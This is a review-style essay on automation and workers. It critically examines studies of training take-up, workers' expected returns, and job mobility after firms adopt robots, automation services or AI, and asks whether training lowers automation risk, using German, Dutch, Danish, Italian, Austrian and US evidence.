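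Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, used a survey of 1,719 Dutch employees to test why workers at high risk of automation learn less than those at low risk. High-risk workers had weaker intentions to learn and felt they had less access to education and to a supportive learning environment. These two differences accounted for the gap in learning, but workers' perception of their automation risk did not.

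This doesn't necessarily contradict Lergetporer and colleagues, who conclude that misperceptions contribute significantly to low participation. In their control group, workers in highly automatable occupations already believed that technology could do 30% of their job, slightly more than the 23% other workers estimated for theirs. If such beliefs encourage training, these workers should have planned more of it than the others, so differences in perceived risk can't explain the training gap. But learning the correct rating gives them an additional reason to train, which can offset an obstacle unrelated to perceptions. Information might therefore narrow the gap even though ignorance didn't create it.

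The Dutch result doesn't fully separate willingness from opportunity, though. Employees whose training requests have been refused may stop planning to learn, which would look like weak intention, while those with no interest in courses may appear to have poor access because they don't know which ones the firm offers.

### What workers expect to gain

*Worker Beliefs About Firm Training* (Brosch, Lergetporer and Schoner, 2025) measures the return workers expect from training, using a May 2024 survey of 3,701 German workers aged 25 to 55. Each person imagined their working life in 2030 twice, once after taking two weeks of firm-sponsored training every year and once after taking none. The expected return is the difference between the two sets of answers.

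On average, workers expected to earn €5,481 a month with training and €5,140 without it. The average expected gain was 8.6%, but the median was 2%, and 46% of workers expected no gain in pay. Workers were more optimistic about other outcomes, putting their chance of promotion at 37% with training and 27% without, and their risk of being laid off at 15% with training and 18% without.

Brosch and colleagues consider the expected gain in pay reasonably accurate, because an analysis of German survey data puts the actual gain at 12.6%. The comparison doesn't establish that workers judge the return correctly, because the two figures describe very different amounts of training. The 12.6% is the estimated gain for people who took part in any job training in the previous year, whereas the respondents imagined two weeks of training every year until 2030. In Brosch and colleagues' own sample, half of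 those who had trained in the past year spent 16 hours or less on it. If the 12.6% were right, workers would be far too pessimistic about the gain from much more training. The estimate may also be too high, because people whose pay was going to rise anyway are more likely to get training.

The survey compares workers by skill, not by automation potential. Workers count as higher-skilled if they do complex specialist work and hold a degree or an advanced vocational qualification, and as lower-skilled otherwise. A tax clerk with an apprenticeship would count as lower-skilled. Less-educated workers tend to have more automatable jobs, so these groups overlap with those in the other studies, but they are not the same.

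Over the past year, 46% of lower-skilled workers took part in training, compared with 67% of higher-skilled workers. Pay expectations do not explain the gap, as both groups expected a gain of between 8% and 9%. But lower-skilled workers thought training would raise their chance of a successful career by only 5.6 points, compared with almost 10 among higher-skilled workers, and their chance of enjoying their tasks by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.8.

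These beliefs explain only a small part of the difference in plans. Higher-skilled workers were 12.4 percentage points more likely to expect at least a week of training in the coming year. Accounting for all the expected returns reduces this gap by 12%, to 10.9 points. When Brosch and colleagues instead accounted for other characteristics of the workers, their firms and the training available to them, the gap fell to 3.5 points. These characteristics include whether the employer offers any training and whether it has turned down a request for training, but also pay, age and firm size, so it is unclear how much of the reduction is due to a lack of training offers.

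The clearest evidence comes from Brosch and colleagues, who asked everyone to imagine the same offer from their employer of 80 hours of training during working hours. The average likelihood of accepting was 81% if the employer paid for everything and 31% if workers had to contribute 20% of their net monthly pay. Higher-skilled workers were only 3.6 percentage points more likely to accept the free course, after adjustment for age, occupational group and a few other characteristics, and 6.8 points more likely to accept the one they had to help pay for. So most of the difference between the groups disappears when everyone gets the same free offer.

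Around 80% of workers said they would accept a hypothetical free course, and less-skilled workers said so almost as often as more-skilled ones. Reluctance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low participation, although a hypothetical offer is easier to accept than a real one, and such high acceptance leaves little room for the groups to differ. Employers also offer less training than workers say they would accept. In the same survey, 22% of workers could not name any type of skill in which their employer offered training, and one in four reported that a supervisor had refused a training request.

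Brosch and colleagues ended the survey with a short experiment on beliefs about training. They told a random group that research had found training to raise pay and improve careers, and that anyone can learn new things with practice. This made lower-skilled workers 3.0 percentage points more likely to accept a free course and 2.8 points more likely to accept one that required a contribution. The effects on higher-skilled workers were about half as large and not significant. The difference between the groups wasn't significant either, so a larger sample is needed to tell whether information narrows the gap. By comparison, making the course free raises acceptance by 50 points.

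Workers' low expectations therefore seem to be the lesser cause, though the two causes can reinforce each other, because a worker who has never been given a useful course has little reason to expect much from the next one. A lower-skilled worker is also right to doubt that a course will lead to promotion or more enjoyable work if the employer has no better job to offer afterwards. The firm may likewise doubt the value of training workers in skills that its machines will soon replace. Nobody has yet repeated the identical-offer test specifically for workers in automatable jobs.

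### The same ratings for workers and employers

Brüll and colleagues showed tax advisors ratings from the same tool that Lergetporer and colleagues used for workers. Both experiments are often summarised as increasing training plans by about 5 percentage points, a similarity that is largely coincidental.

| | Workers | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Employees in occupations rated 50% or more | Tax advisors |
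| Change in belief about automation potential | +12.9 points for their own job | +13.1 points for tax clerks |
| Question about training | How likely are you to take a course of at least 120 hours in two years? | Is your office planning investments or further training on automation? |
| Answer | 0% to 100% | Yes or no |
| Level without the ratings | 37.6% | 76% |
| Effect | +4.6 points | about +5 points |

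The workers' figure is the average change in a person's likelihood of taking a long course. The employers' figure is the change in the share of offices that plan any training or investment. Suppose 100 offices have nine employees each, and five more of these offices now plan training. If each of those five sends one clerk to an eight-hour seminar, the 900 employees receive 40 more hours of training in total. If instead all 900 employees become 4.6 points more likely to take a 120-hour course, and act accordingly, about 41 more of them take one, which adds nearly 5,000 hours.

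Lergetporer and colleagues compared workers who had seen their rating with workers who had not, so the 4.6 points are an effect of seeing the rating. The employers' 5 points, however, may partly reflect what advisors believed before they saw any ratings.

Workers and employers changed their beliefs by similar amounts, but the change means different things to each group, so dividing each effect by it would not show that they are equally responsive. A worker who revises an estimate upwards learns about their own prospects, while an advisor learns about the prospects of the office and its staff, and may see a chance to earn more where the clerk sees a threat. Workers in highly automatable occupations became 0.16 standard deviations more worried about their future, mainly because they expected technology to replace many of their tasks or their job to disappear.

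Workers and employers also changed their plans in ways that don't fully match. Workers' plans to reskill increased most, by 5.2 points, but a tax office has little reason to pay for reskilling. The advisors thought mainly of training useful in their own offices. Upskilling in new tax software could suit both groups, but the worker experiment didn't ask about course content, and many of the employers' courses would probably be much shorter than 120 hours.

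Most workers also could not carry out their plans without help. After seeing the rating, workers in highly automatable occupations were willing to give up 11.6% of their wage during a course, instead of 9.0%. For a clerk who earns €3,500 a month and spends three full weeks on a 120-hour course, that is a total of about €280 instead of €220. Someone else would have to pay the rest of the clerk's wage for those weeks, and probably the course fees too.

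## Do workers at automating firms stay, change jobs inside the firm or leave?

Outcomes differ between countries and technologies. In German industries that installed more robots, workers stayed longer with their employers, often in a different occupation. Dutch workers became more likely to leave after their firms spent heavily on automation. Small Danish firms that adopted AI grew more slowly than before, mainly because they hired fewer people. These findings come from records of what people did, whereas much of the evidence on training is weaker because it relies on plans that people may not follow. But the records seldom show whether anyone took a course or why a job ended.

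### Moving up in a reorganised firm

Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), in *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers*, followed people at West German firms from the early 1990s to 2010. Every three years, firms reported in an IAB survey whether they had delegated decisions, introduced teamwork, set up profit centres (units that calculate their own costs and results) or restructured departments. The researchers linked the answers to the social security records of everyone who had worked at these firms, and classified occupations as mainly routine, manual (such as driving or nursing) or abstract (such as planning, research or management). A warehouse worker who becomes a technician, for example, moves from a routine to an abstract job.

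A firm can make any of the four changes without automating. For example, an office that merges two bookkeeping departments and buys no software counts as having reorganised. But reorganisation often accompanies new technology, and firms that made three or four of the changes invested more than twice as much in IT per employee as firms that made none.

Routine jobs declined faster at firms that reorganised. Each reorganisation lowered the share of employment in routine jobs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points over three years, compared with an average fall of 1.2 points. The table shows where the people who had held those jobs went.

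| Effect of each change per 1,000 routine workers | After three years | After six years |
|---|---:|---:|
| In an abstract job at the same firm | +1.1 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| In an abstract job at another firm | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| In a manual job | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.6 |
| Not in employment | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Still in a routine job | −2.2 (not significant) | −4.9 |

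Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg say that 69% of affected routine workers move up to abstract jobs within three years. That is 1.5 out of 2.2 workers per 1,000, and the 2.2 is an imprecise estimate. Even if a firm made all four changes, only about 6 more of every 1,000 routine workers would move up within three years, a noticeable increase on the average of 29. Nearly all the others would stay in routine work or leave for other reasons.

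The six-year result is also less favourable. Of the 4.9 people per 1,000 who no longer did routine work, just over a third had moved up, a third had gone into manual jobs and slightly under a third were not employed. Manual jobs paid about as much as routine ones on average, so moving into them wasn't necessarily a loss, but it wasn't upskilling. Most of the additional upward moves were now to other firms. Some firms may have trained people who then left, as Becker's argument about general skills would suggest, or firms that hadn't reorganised may have promoted their own routine workers by then.

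Each reorganisation raised the share of a firm's employees in training by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 17.6%. People with an apprenticeship or a degree benefited more than those with neither. The researchers conclude that firms retrained routine workers for abstract jobs. This is plausible, but the survey recorded only how many people each firm trained, so we don't know whether the workers who moved into abstract jobs were the ones trained. The firms also hired more people, some of whom may have already had the new skills.

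Differences between firms give some indirect support to the retraining explanation. At firms without apprentices, reorganising had no effect on upward moves. At a firm where apprentices made up 11% of the workforce, each reorganisation led about 5 more routine workers per 1,000 to move up, mostly within the firm. Firms with apprentices already have trainers and teaching experience, which should make it cheaper to retrain adults. Upward moves also increased only at firms in an employers' association, which the researchers use as a proxy for union recognition. German unions offer subsidised courses and advise firms on training, which could explain this result, but these firms may also differ from others in many other ways.

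Older workers fared worse. Among routine workers aged 55 to 59, each change reduced the number still in work three years later by about 13 per 1,000, from an average of 416. Most of those who left never returned, so they had probably retired early. Workers so close to retirement and their employers have little reason to invest in new skills, which may partly explain why these workers left. The loss of routine tasks can't be the only reason, because people over 55 in abstract jobs left at almost the same rate, as did those with degrees. Firms may simply use a reorganisation to offer early retirement.

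### Longer stays in industries with more robots

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied robots, which clearly automate work. They followed 720,562 German manufacturing workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for the next 20 years. German industries might buy robots because business is good, which would also make jobs more secure, so they used robot installations in the same industries in other rich countries to predict installations in Germany.

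A quarter of the workers were in industries that added at least 26.1 robots per 1,000 workers, and another quarter were in industries that added 5.5 or fewer. The table uses the published estimates to compare workers at these two levels of exposure, in additional days of employment over the 20 years.

| | Same occupational field | Different occupational field | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original plant | +71 | +101 | +171 |
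| Other employers | −124 | −18 | −141 |
| Total | −53 | +83 | +30 |

More exposed workers spent 171 more days at their original plant, 101 of them in a different occupational field, and 141 fewer days with other employers. Their total employment rose by 30 days, which is not statistically significant. Robots therefore led workers to change occupation more and employer less. The figures count days rather than moves, so a worker who changed occupation in 1996 and stayed in the new one adds much more to them than one who did so in 2012.

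The evidence that people changed occupations is stronger than the evidence that they moved into better ones. In regions more exposed to robots, people who stayed at their plant seem to have moved into occupations that paid more, employed more graduates and involved less routine work. But regions with similar industries tend to experience the same shocks, and when Dauth and colleagues allow for this, none of these improvements is significant even at the 10% level.

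It is also unclear how people learned the new work. The administrative records don't include workplace courses, and the researchers found no sign that existing workers went to university. A machine operator who became a technician may have taken a long course, learned from colleagues or already had the skills.

The main limitation is that the robot data are by industry. A worker at a car-parts factory without robots has the same measured exposure as one at a factory full of them. If the factories that bought robots grew and kept their staff while their competitors shrank, the industry average would combine both outcomes. The study is good evidence about careers in robot-using industries, but weaker evidence about what firms do with their staff after buying robots.

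Firms may also have kept people because dismissing them was difficult. In regions with above-average union membership, robots increased employment at the original plant about twice as much as elsewhere, although the difference is within the margin of error. This explanation would fit Brunello and colleagues' finding that technology reduced training mainly in countries with weak employment protection.

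Dauth and colleagues conclude that people who stayed gained while those forced to leave lost income. Exposed workers did earn less from other employers over the 20 years, but they also spent fewer days with them. At the sample's average daily earnings, the fewer days account for nearly nine tenths of the fall. Much of the fall could mean that fewer people moved, so we can learn little from it about how those who did leave fared. The losses are clearer for machine operators, whose total earnings over 20 years differed by about 41% of one year's pay between the two levels of exposure in the table.

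### More departures from Dutch firms

Dutch data can identify which firms automated and when. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey in which firms report how much they pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The 2020 draft covers 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016, and counts 10,422 of them as automating because this spending, as a share of their costs, jumped to at least three times the usual level.

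Firms that automated grew faster than firms that didn't, so comparing their workers directly would be misleading. The researchers instead compared workers at firms that had just automated with similar workers at firms that would automate at least five years later. They limited the main analysis to people who had worked at the firm for three years or more.

Departures rose gradually. By the fifth year, counting the year of automation as the first, the yearly rate of leaving was 12.5% at firms that had automated and 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent 13 more days out of work than the comparison group's 82 days. They lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings according to the published article, and 10%, or about €4,000, according to the draft. Benefits replaced only about 15% of the loss.

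Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss to fewer days worked. But 13 days is less than 4% of a year, so at average pay it accounts for only about two fifths of the loss. The rest may reflect above-average pay among the people who stopped working, or a fall in daily pay too small to detect with confidence. Some workers also lost much more than the average. For example, if automation caused 10 out of 100 workers to leave and only they lost income, each would lose 90% of a year's earnings.

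The losses were larger for older workers, people with a middle level of education and those at smaller firms. This fits the earlier argument that small firms are less able to spread the risk of training, and they also have fewer other jobs to offer. But automation can also increase departures from large employers. *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms*, which uses a similar design, finds that automation at multinationals had raised departures by about 24 percentage points by the fourth year, when about a third of the comparison group had left.

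According to the draft, people who had joined within the previous three years were no more likely to leave after the firm automated. They may have adapted more easily because they had fewer skills specific to the old way of working. The firm may also have hired some of them for the new system, in which case we can learn little from them about how well newcomers cope.

The Dutch records do not include occupations. If a clerk stops entering invoices and starts advising clients at the same firm, the records show only that the clerk stayed. The study therefore can't measure how many people the firms retrained or moved to other jobs, or whether this kept people from leaving.

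### Why the Dutch and German results differ

The kind of technology explains part of the difference. When Bessen and colleagues studied large purchases of computers instead of automation services, they found no loss of earnings and no rise in departures. A clerk still has to operate a computer, while a self-service checkout does much of a cashier's job. Within the Netherlands, robots also had different effects from automation services. *Automation and young workers' job trajectories* (Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant effect of Dutch firms' robot use between 2009 and 2020 on workers' overall chance of being employed. But workers who did replaceable routine work or had little education lost earnings and employment.

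Genz and colleagues compared German firms without relying on industry averages. Between 2011 and 2016, 29% of firms invested mainly in non-digital equipment, 49% in older digital technology such as computers and industrial robots, and 22% in newer technology such as AI and self-controlling production systems. Workers at firms that invested in the older digital technology spent more days in employment than workers at the non-digital firms. At firms that invested in the newer technology, workers' pay grew faster but their employment was no more stable. Most of these gains were at service firms.

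These results look much more favourable than the Dutch ones, but the studies compare different things. The Dutch study identifies sudden bursts of spending on automation, whereas the German one groups firms by what they mainly invested in over five years. Workers at the German adopters were also better qualified and had more stable careers before the investments. The researchers adjust for many such differences, but some of the gains may still be ones these workers would have made anyway.

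The averages also combine gains for some workers with losses for others. According to a Brookings policy brief on the same data, employment at adopting firms was less stable for people doing simple tasks and more stable for experts doing complex work. The brief also describes a related study by Genz and Schnabel of firms that introduced the newest digital technologies for the first time. People in non-routine cognitive jobs, which many had thought safe, became more likely to leave these firms. Most of them found work elsewhere, so they spent little more time out of employment than similar people at other firms.

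Departures don't always rise after firms adopt technology. They didn't clearly change after AI adoption in Muehlemann's 2025 analysis of German firms, and they fell at the Italian firms that Cirillo and colleagues studied. Danish firms employed fewer people after buying machinery, but separations didn't rise, which suggests that the firms reduced employment by hiring less.

### The people firms don't hire

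Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found the same kind of adjustment among Danish firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They matched an official survey of technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in Denmark. For each firm, they estimated an employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far employment later departed from it. They then compared adopters with firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

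| Adopters' employment by late 2025 | Relative to their earlier trend |
|---|---:|
| All adopters, compared with non-adopters | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents | about −15% |
| Larger adopters | no significant change |
| Occupations more exposed to AI | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |

(A full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time employee, so two half-time employees count as one.)

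The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell far below trend, and separations did not drive the decline. The shortfall was larger among young graduates. Wages did not respond. Larger adopters kept their total employment on trend but shifted it from exposed to less exposed occupations. They could have moved existing staff, which would be internal mobility, or replaced people who left with people in other occupations, which would not.

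A firm can fall below trend and still grow. Suppose a firm has 50 employees at the end of 2022 and has been growing by 6% a year. At that rate, it would have nearly 60 employees three years later. If growth slows to 2% a year, it would have 53, which is 11% below trend but more than it started with. This could have happened without any existing employee leaving because of AI, although people looking for a job would find fewer openings.

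The trend is also the weakest part of the comparison. Two years is a short period from which to predict the next three, especially when it followed the pandemic. If adopters had been growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, they would probably have fallen behind their trend later even without AI. The gap would then have widened steadily, as it did, from about 6% after two years to 11% by late 2025. A slowdown at non-adopters in the same industry corrects for this only if it was as large.

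The difference in hiring is concentrated in exposed occupations, which makes AI a more convincing explanation, because an ordinary slowdown should affect other jobs too. But it could also mean that these firms had hired too many programmers and marketing staff during the recovery. A firm's wider strategy could also explain both why it adopted AI and why it hired less. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the difference, and about half of adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable.

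The result can be consistent with Humlum and Vestergaard's near-zero estimates of the effect of chatbots on employment at Danish workplaces. Those estimates run only to 2024, when the gap was still smaller, and an average across workplaces could hide a decline at small ones. Bonin and colleagues also find little effect on the whole economy, because the adopters that fell behind employ too few people. Only about a quarter of the employment lost in exposed industries is due to adopters falling behind similar firms.

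Some of the adjustment to robots had already fallen on people entering the labour market. Dauth and colleagues estimate that each additional robot in Germany meant about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs. Just over half of that loss came from young people who did not enter manufacturing after 1994. Service employment grew enough to offset the loss, so many of them probably started work in services instead. In the more exposed regions, more young people got degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships. These regional estimates are imprecise, but they fit the plans of the Swiss recruiters, who would take fewer apprentices if they expected automation.

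Young people who do get into automating firms may be better off. Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues tracked Italian workers aged up to 30 from early 2018 to mid-2023. Those at firms that had invested in technologies such as robotics or big data were about 8% to 10% more likely to be employed over time than those at other firms. Italy banned dismissals during the pandemic until the summer of 2021, so the study also covers what happened to workers once firms could dismiss them again.

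This is consistent with the fall in hiring. If a firm used to take on ten young people a year and now takes only the four most qualified, those four may have excellent careers while the other six look elsewhere. The study starts with people who got a job, so it can't show what happened to the people an automating firm would otherwise have hired. It adjusts for education, contract type and firm size, but the researchers accept that other differences may explain part of the advantage.

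### Did people choose to leave?

Records of separations usually don't show whether an office dismissed a clerk or a competitor hired him away. Some moves would be hard to classify even if we knew all the facts. If a clerk expects to lose his job to new bookkeeping software and finds another first, it isn't obvious whether he chose to move or had to.

In the Netherlands, departures, days without work and unemployment benefits all rose after automation, while daily pay did not. This suggests that a good share of the departures were forced, since people who quit voluntarily usually can't claim such benefits. The evidence is indirect, though. BenefitsPRO's *Higher skilled workers more likely to leave when firms automate* (2019) reported of an earlier draft that the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether people had quit or lost their jobs. Early retirement is even harder to interpret.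 It increased by 0.3 percentage points, from 1.7%, in the fifth year, which could reflect an attractive offer or the lack of any other job.

The German specialists who left automating firms and quickly found other work look more like people who chose to move, but a dismissed worker with several months' notice can also start a new job without becoming unemployed. Data on pay in the next job would help show whether they chose to move, since people who do tend to earn more afterwards. Pay wouldn't be conclusive, because some people accept less for shorter hours or a better manager.

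Italy's employment register is more useful here because it records the reason each job ended, such as dismissal or retirement. If researchers linked these reasons to the date on which each firm adopted a technology, they could test whether dismissals or resignations rose afterwards. The register still wouldn't show who resigned under pressure, so the best data would also include interviews. Workers could say whether they had wanted to leave and whether the firm had first offered them another job or training.

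Moves inside a firm can be unwelcome too, for example when a bookkeeper has to switch to telephone support. On average, the German moves from routine to abstract jobs look more like promotions. In Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg's data, pay grew by about 4.5% for people who made such a move within their firm and by 2.5% for those who stayed in routine jobs at the same firm. This difference is modest given that abstract jobs paid about a third more on average. Those who moved up may have started in the lowest-paid abstract jobs, or may already have been well paid. We also can't tell from an average how many people would rather have kept their old job.

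### Does automation potential drive job mobility?

Blanas, Gancia and Lee's *Who Is Afraid of Machines?* (2019) doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether anyone changed jobs, though it is cited for the claim that automation drives job mobility. It uses industry data from ten rich countries between 1982 and 2005 to estimate how software and robots affected demand for workers by education, age and sex. Demand fell for less educated, younger and female workers, especially in manufacturing, and rose for highly educated, older and male workers, especially in services.

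Demand for a group of workers can change even if nobody changes jobs. Suppose an industry employs 40 people under 35 and 60 older people, and ten years later it employs 30 under 35 and 70 older. Younger workers may have left for other industries, but it is also possible that they all stayed, some turned 35 and the firms hired fewer beginners. Similarly, an industry's workforce can become more educated because older workers with little schooling retire and graduates replace them.

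Studies that follow individual workers show that automation affects different kinds of mobility in different ways. In Germany, robots led more workers to change occupation but fewer to change employer. In the Netherlands, automation led more workers to leave their firms, but we don't know how many changed jobs within them. If AI has reduced hiring at small Danish firms, other workers may have found it harder to change employer because there were fewer vacancies. Total mobility could therefore rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the country and which moves one counts.

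None of these studies tests whether automation potential by itself makes people change jobs. They mainly examine what firms or industries actually did, such as reorganising, using robots or AI, or spending on automation. Bonin and colleagues compare occupations by their exposure to AI, and Battisti, Brunetti and colleagues by how susceptible their tasks are to automation, but both use the comparison to see whose employment differs most at firms that have adopted technology. A tax clerk's automation potential is rated 100% whether or not the office has bought any software, so the rating can't explain why clerks leave one office and stay at another. It could still influence mobility through expectations, since seeing a high rating made workers more inclined to retrain for another occupation. Bachmann and Klauser found a link between fear of job loss and job changes, but this is weaker support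 because exposure to robots did not add to that fear.

A proper test would link occupations' automation ratings to career records and to the dates on which firms adopted technology. If the potential for automation affects mobility by itself, workers in highly automatable occupations should become more mobile as their occupation's rating rises, even at firms that haven't automated. If only adoption matters, their mobility should change only at firms that have automated. Comparing occupations with high and low ratings wouldn't be enough, because warehouse workers may change jobs more often than nurses for reasons unrelated to automation.

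## Does training lower a worker's risk from automation or open up new jobs?

Trained workers do less automatable work than untrained workers in the same occupation, but some of that difference probably existed before the training. For people who have lost their jobs, courses seem to help mainly when they lead to a different occupation. People who move to another job without new skills recover much less of what they lost, because the jobs most similar to an automated one are often automatable too.

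### Safer tasks in the same occupation

Falck, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Firm Training, Automation, and Wages* that training lowers a worker's automation risk by 3.8 percentage points, or 8% of the average risk. They use the 37-country survey described at the start. In a 2024 working paper, Falck and colleagues estimated a reduction of 4.7 points.

Their measure of risk goes back to a workshop at Oxford in 2013, where engineering researchers judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations. Later researchers used Canadian survey data to estimate how strongly each task predicts an occupation's risk. Falck and colleagues apply those weights to each worker's own answers:

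risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* is how often the worker does a task, from never to every day, and each *b* is the weight of that task. The formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. Negotiating, influencing others and solving complex problems lower the score, while working with one's hands and solving simple problems raise it. The score describes what people do at work, and the survey doesn't show whether any of them later lost a job to a machine.

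Trained workers did all of these tasks more often than untrained ones, but the difference was much larger for the tasks that count as safe from automation. The share who negotiated at least once a week was 10.9 percentage points higher, and the share who planned other people's work was 10.2 points higher. For manual dexterity, the difference was only 2.6 points. This pattern could arise because courses prepare people for more demanding work. It could also arise if a firm promotes a clerk to team leader, which changes the clerk's tasks, and then sends the clerk on a management course.

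### Making untrained workers comparable

Falck and colleagues use entropy balancing, which weights untrained workers so that, as a group, they resemble the trained ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 trained clerks have a degree, but only 30 of 100 untrained clerks do. Untrained clerks have an average automation risk of 40% if they have a degree and 55% if they don't, so the untrained average is 50.5%. If the trained average is 42%, the raw gap is 8.5 points. Entropy balancing gives each untrained graduate a weight of 2 and every other untrained clerk a weight of 4/7. Graduates then make up 60% of both groups, the untrained average falls to 46%, and the gap shrinks to 4 points.

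The real procedure matches both the averages and the spread of many characteristics at once, including age, schooling, parents' education, firm size, occupation and numeracy test score. The numeracy score is useful because most studies of training measure ability only by years of schooling. In the working paper, the estimates shrink as the comparison becomes stricter.

| Trained compared with untrained workers | Automation risk | Hourly wage |
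|---|---:|---:|
| In the same country and industry | −8.4 points | +20.8% |
| Also in the same broad occupation | −5.6 points | +13.4% |
| Also with the same numeracy | −5.1 points | +11.3% |
| Also with other characteristics the same | −4.3 points | +8.9% |
| With entropy balancing | −4.7 points | +8.2% |

Comparing trained and untrained workers with the same automation risk reduces the 8.2% wage gain by only about a fifth. In the published article, the lower risk accounts for 15% of the wage return. Most of the wage gain therefore has little to do with automation risk, at least as this score measures it.

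The wage gain is also suspiciously large. Falck and colleagues point out that it is about what an extra year of schooling brings, yet the median trained worker spent four days in training. Some of these workers train every year, so the gain may have built up over time. But other studies suggest that conventional methods overstate the return to training. These studies compared people who took a course with people who had planned to take one but missed it for random reasons.

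### Did firms pick people whose work was already safer?

Entropy balancing can't correct for differences that the survey doesn't measure. A firm may prefer to train people who already handle difficult cases, because they learn faster or it wants to keep them. The trained workers would then have tasks that are harder to automate than their colleagues' tasks, even if the course taught them nothing.

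The German data allow a better test because some participants answered the survey in both 2012 and 2015. Among 1,585 workers, those who had trained in 2014 had an automation risk 7.6 points lower in 2015 than comparable untrained workers. The difference was 6.3 points when Falck and colleagues also controlled for each person's risk in 2012, and it stayed near 6 when they added earlier training and pay. So the trained workers' safer jobs in 2012 explain only a small part of the gap.

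But when the researchers compared the same people over time, training lowered risk by only 1.5 points. The margin of error runs from a 3.2-point fall to a 0.3-point rise, which excludes even the 3.8-point fall in the published article. They attribute the smaller estimate to the short interval, in which few people's training or tasks changed much. The short interval explains why the estimate is imprecise, but not why it is only a quarter as large. The more obvious explanation is that people who get training differ in lasting ways from people who don't.

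This comparison could also be too strict. Workers who had trained before the 2012 interview still had a risk about 4 points lower in 2015. If the earlier training caused that, the comparison misses a lasting benefit, because it treats someone who trained then but not in 2014 as untrained in 2015. The survey's questions about tasks also differed between the two years, which makes changes hard to measure. I would treat 3.8 points as the upper end of training's effect on the average worker's tasks, and the true effect could be half that or less.

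The working paper reported larger benefits for women, particularly older women, but the published article reports similar effects across gender, age and education. If the published result is right, the less-educated workers who get little training would benefit from it about as much as those who get more.

Training that an employer at least partly paid for was associated with a larger fall in automation risk and a larger rise in pay than training that was free or that the employer didn't finance. Falck and colleagues suggest that employers choose courses more carefully when they want a return on them. A firm can also let workers use what they have learned, whereas a clerk who takes an evening class in negotiation may go back to entering invoices. But firms are also more likely to pay for training for someone they already intend to promote, which could explain part of the difference.

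### When the old job has gone

Training has to help unemployed people find a new job, since they have no current job whose tasks it could change. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer (2021) tested whether it does in *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training*, using almost two decades of Austrian administrative data. People with a higher automation risk were less likely to find work, and this disadvantage grew over time. Public training counteracted it, but became less effective in later years.

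The unemployed who enter training may be more motivated than those who don't, or may have failed to find work on their own. An earlier version of *Automation, unemployment, and the role of labor market training* accounts for this by modelling how quickly people find a job together with how they enter training, allowing for hidden traits, such as motivation, that affect both. This is better than comparing participants with everyone else, but it relies on assumptions about how the hidden traits work.

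Those who found work got better-paid and more stable jobs over time. This may partly reflect who found work, because average pay in the new jobs also rises if only the best-qualified people find one. In their 2019 working paper, Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer described a trade-off between the number and quality of jobs, and found that training had mixed effects on pay. The Austrian results are therefore stronger evidence that training gets people back to work than that it gets them into better jobs.

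### What an American success score measures

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) provides most federally funded training and job-search help in the US. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined more than 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. They conclude that the programme rarely moves people into work less exposed to automation.

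To measure success, they constructed a Retrainability Index that compares each person's job before the programme with the job afterwards:

index = 0.5 × wage change + 0.25 × fall in routine cognitive work + 0.25 × fall in routine manual work

Each part runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no change. The routine scores are assigned to whole occupations, so they don't capture changes in tasks within an occupation. Suppose a cashier returns to the same kind of job at higher pay and scores 0.4 for wages. The index is 0.2, which counts as a success, although the job is as automatable as before. Another cashier who moves to much less routine work but takes a pay cut could score zero overall.

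Among people with usable records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Most of them had no retraining, so these figures don't show that retraining failed. Only about 4.5% of the participation periods included formal training. The rest involved lighter help such as job matching and careers advice, and people who get help looking for a job often look for the kind they already know.

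People who trained changed their work more. About 39% of them moved to an occupation with less routine cognitive work and 29% to one with less routine manual work, compared with about 22% of those without training. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase, though 39% is nearly double 22%. Before training, the most common occupations were customer service representative and cashier. Afterwards, 16% of trainees drove heavy lorries and another 13% were nurses or medical assistants. But the average change in routine work was small, and lorry drivers' jobs are safe only while self-driving lorries remain rare.

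Training can help even when workers return to the same occupation. A researcher on another study of the programme told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a fair number of trainees go back to the same type of job, probably after gaining skills or credentials that help them get in. Many had lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology, such as the closure of a regional office. A bookkeeper whose employer moved away, for example, may benefit more from a current certificate than from changing occupations.

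### Recovery from a temporary low

More than three quarters of trainees in the index earned more after the programme than before it, adjusted for inflation. Part of this gain would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to enter training when their earnings are unusually low, a pattern economists call an Ashenfelter dip. For example, a warehouse worker who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might lose shifts and earn $5,000 just before starting a course, then earn $7,500 afterwards. This counts as a gain of $2,500, although the worker still earns $500 less than usual.

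In 2023, trainees had also earned roughly half as much as other participants before the programme, a gap of about $2,600 a quarter. A full-time job at an ordinary wage would be a large improvement for many of them, with or without a course. People who had lost well-paid jobs found it harder to match their old salaries.

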